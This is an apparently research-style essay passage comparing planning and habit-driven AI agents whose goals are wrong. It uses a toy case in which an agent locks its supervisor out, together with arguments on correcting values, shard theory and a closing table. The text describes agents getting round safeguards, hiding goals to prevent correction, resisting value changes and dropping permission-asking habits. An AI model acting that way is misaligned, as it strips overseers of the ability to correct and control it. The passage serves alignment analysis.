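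Hubinger and colleagues present the model only as a sketch, and it assumes that every situation needs a completely different response, which is rarely true. Still, it suggests that a fair comparison between an equally skilled planner and habit-driven agent may seldom be possible in varied surroundings, because training would tend to produce the planner. Developers could make a habit-driven agent more likely by penalising computing time. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a planner develops anyway, the same penalty favours planners with a simple substitute for the intended goal.

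### Telling an agent that its goal is worthless

We can correct a planner only if we can change the value it acts on. In the toy case, this took one line of arithmetic. But even goal-directed rats kept pressing for pellets based on the pellets' old value until they had eaten some while full.

Byrnes gives a reason to expect something similar in a planning AI agent, whose desires change through reward rather than through what people tell it. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, you gain a belief, but your desires don't change.

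How the agent responds when people tell it that the wall is worthless therefore depends on why it values the wall. If it goes there only because it believes there is a coin, learning that the coin has gone immediately reduces the wall's value to 0. Being told that the wall is worthless has the same effect if the agent values it only because its supervisor asked for it. But if the agent values the wall for its own sake, it learns only that other people don't, and $V$ stays at 1.

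The message could even make matters worse, because it gives the agent reason to expect more interference. Suppose the agent's estimate of the chance of being stopped rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Going directly is then worth only 0.4, while locking the supervisor out is still worth 0.95, so the advantage of locking the supervisor out grows from 0.25 to 0.55.

Language models receive many of their goals in words, so a verbal correction might work better on them than on this agent, but checking that it has worked is harder. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations in pairs. The two prompts in a pair differed only in what would follow if the work succeeded, such as how many lives it would save in one country or another. Blind judges compared the two pieces. If a model's preferences acted as incentives, it should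 have done better work for the outcome it preferred. The paper reports that they did not act as incentives. So a model that ranks an outcome last when asked after a correction may still work for that outcome as well as it did before.

A supervisor could also change the value directly, which Byrnes thinks should work as instantly as steering a car. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd, who has worked on computer models of the brain, proposes doing this through the critic, which estimates how good things are. Developers would get the system to think about something like human flourishing, then raise the value the critic gives to whatever is active at that moment. The same method could presumably lower the value of a wall.

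Herd acknowledges in the comments on the essay that a person acting from habit may not consult the critic at all. The CoinRun agents, which ran past the spot their critic rated highest, suggest that the same can be true of software. A commenter used heroin to illustrate another difficulty. A person's reward system would rate heroin very highly if they tried it, but they may not want to try it because of what they have learned over their life. That information is stored in how they choose their actions, so editing only the critic could miss it.

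An AI agent could also learn the new value as the rats did, by experiencing the outcome after the change. Its developers would have to leave learning switched on and make sure the agent visited the wall under the new reward. A planner that foresaw that the visit would change its values might avoid it, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes.

### Many values at once

The agent in the toy case has a single goal. According to shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of human values, people's values are instead many separate tendencies, or shards. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. For example, a child who has often enjoyed juice has a juice shard. When active, it pushes the child toward plans the child expects to lead to juice, while other shards may push against the same plans.

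Shards resemble habits in that situations trigger them. But shards can also favour a plan because of its predicted result, which a habit in the psychologists' sense can't do. Shard theory therefore describes agents that don't fit neatly into either category, planner or habit-driven.

If trained AI agents are like this, a wrong goal may be only one of several influences on what they do. In the toy case, the wall's value adds 0.25 to the case for locking the supervisor out. Suppose the agent also tends to cooperate with people, because of other training, and this subtracts 0.3. The total is −0.05, so the agent doesn't lock the supervisor out, even though it plans as well as before and its goal is still wrong.

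Byrnes doubts that such a balance would last. *My AGI Threat Model* describes someone who wants both to eat candy and to stay healthy. When the craving is weak, they throw out all the candy and arrange to buy less in future. An AI agent might likewise use planning to suppress its own tendency to cooperate, and it would be hard to predict which of its desires would win. Byrnes therefore thinks that even one motivation that resists correction could cause trouble.

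Critics of shard theory also question how reassuring it is about AI. They argue that people learn to cooperate among others who respond to their behavior, while a very powerful system might not depend on anyone's response. Defenders answer that this learning depends on rewards inside a person's brain, and that developers could supply suitable rewards without being the agent's equals. Neither side has tested this on a powerful system. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their old preferences after training on a new goal, which shows that training can leave several values in one agent, but not that different situations activate different values.

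### Planning for a goal that a cue triggers

A driver who has moved house turns onto the old road without thinking, finds the bridge closed, and plans a clever detour to the old address. The familiar road triggered the goal that the detour serves, and the driver never considered whether the old house was still worth reaching.

Rewards could produce this combination by influencing the choice of goals as well as the choice of actions. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues cite findings that rewards influence both in people. An AI agent of this kind might plan well with a world model, yet value the wall at 1 whenever the wall came into view, regardless of what it had since learned about it. In the toy case, it would lock the supervisor out, as the planner does, and ignore the devaluation, as the habit-driven agent does. It would reach the wall in all 100 runs, compared with 50 for the planner after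 a correction halfway through and 70 for the habit-driven agent.

Planning and habit can also combine in the opposite way, with habits carrying out what a planner has chosen. Herd expects the critic's values to guide planning and, over time, to train new habits. Habits learned in pursuit of a wrong goal could then outlast it. If developers corrected the planner's goal after a year of use, an agent that had kept learning during that year might still perform routines it had learned in pursuit of the old one.

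*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) found that people suppressed a habit when it conflicted with their goal and used it when it agreed. Suppressing habits this way is useful when the goal is right and the habit is out of date, but it could be dangerous in an agent with the wrong goal and good habits. For example, training may have given a planning agent the habit of asking permission before it deletes anything. If the agent can suppress habits that conflict with its goal, it will suppress this one when asking gets in the way.

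### Conditions under which each is worse

The comparisons in the table assume that both agents have the same unintended goal or tendency, and the same power to affect things.

| Condition | Worse agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is unlike anything in training | Planner | It can work out a way round, while a habit gets past only by luck |
| Training rewarded getting round that safeguard | Habit, once the goal is worthless | Both get round it at first, but only the planner then stops |
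| The agent foresees a correction and its goal extends beyond it | Planner | It has a reason to hide its goal or prevent the change |
| Developers can change the goal's value early, and the agent can't interfere | Habit | The planner stops at once, while the habit needs retraining |
| People only tell the agent that the goal is worthless, and it values the goal for its own sake | Planner | It keeps its goal and may expect more interference |
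| The agent pursues the outcome only as a means, and people correct its belief about what the outcome leads to | Habit | The planner changes course, while the habit doesn't use the belief |
| The action also defeats the agent's own goal | Habit | A planner that predicts this has a reason to stop |
| A cue triggers the goal and the agent plans how to reach it | A mixture of the two | It gets round safeguards and also ignores the goal's loss of value |
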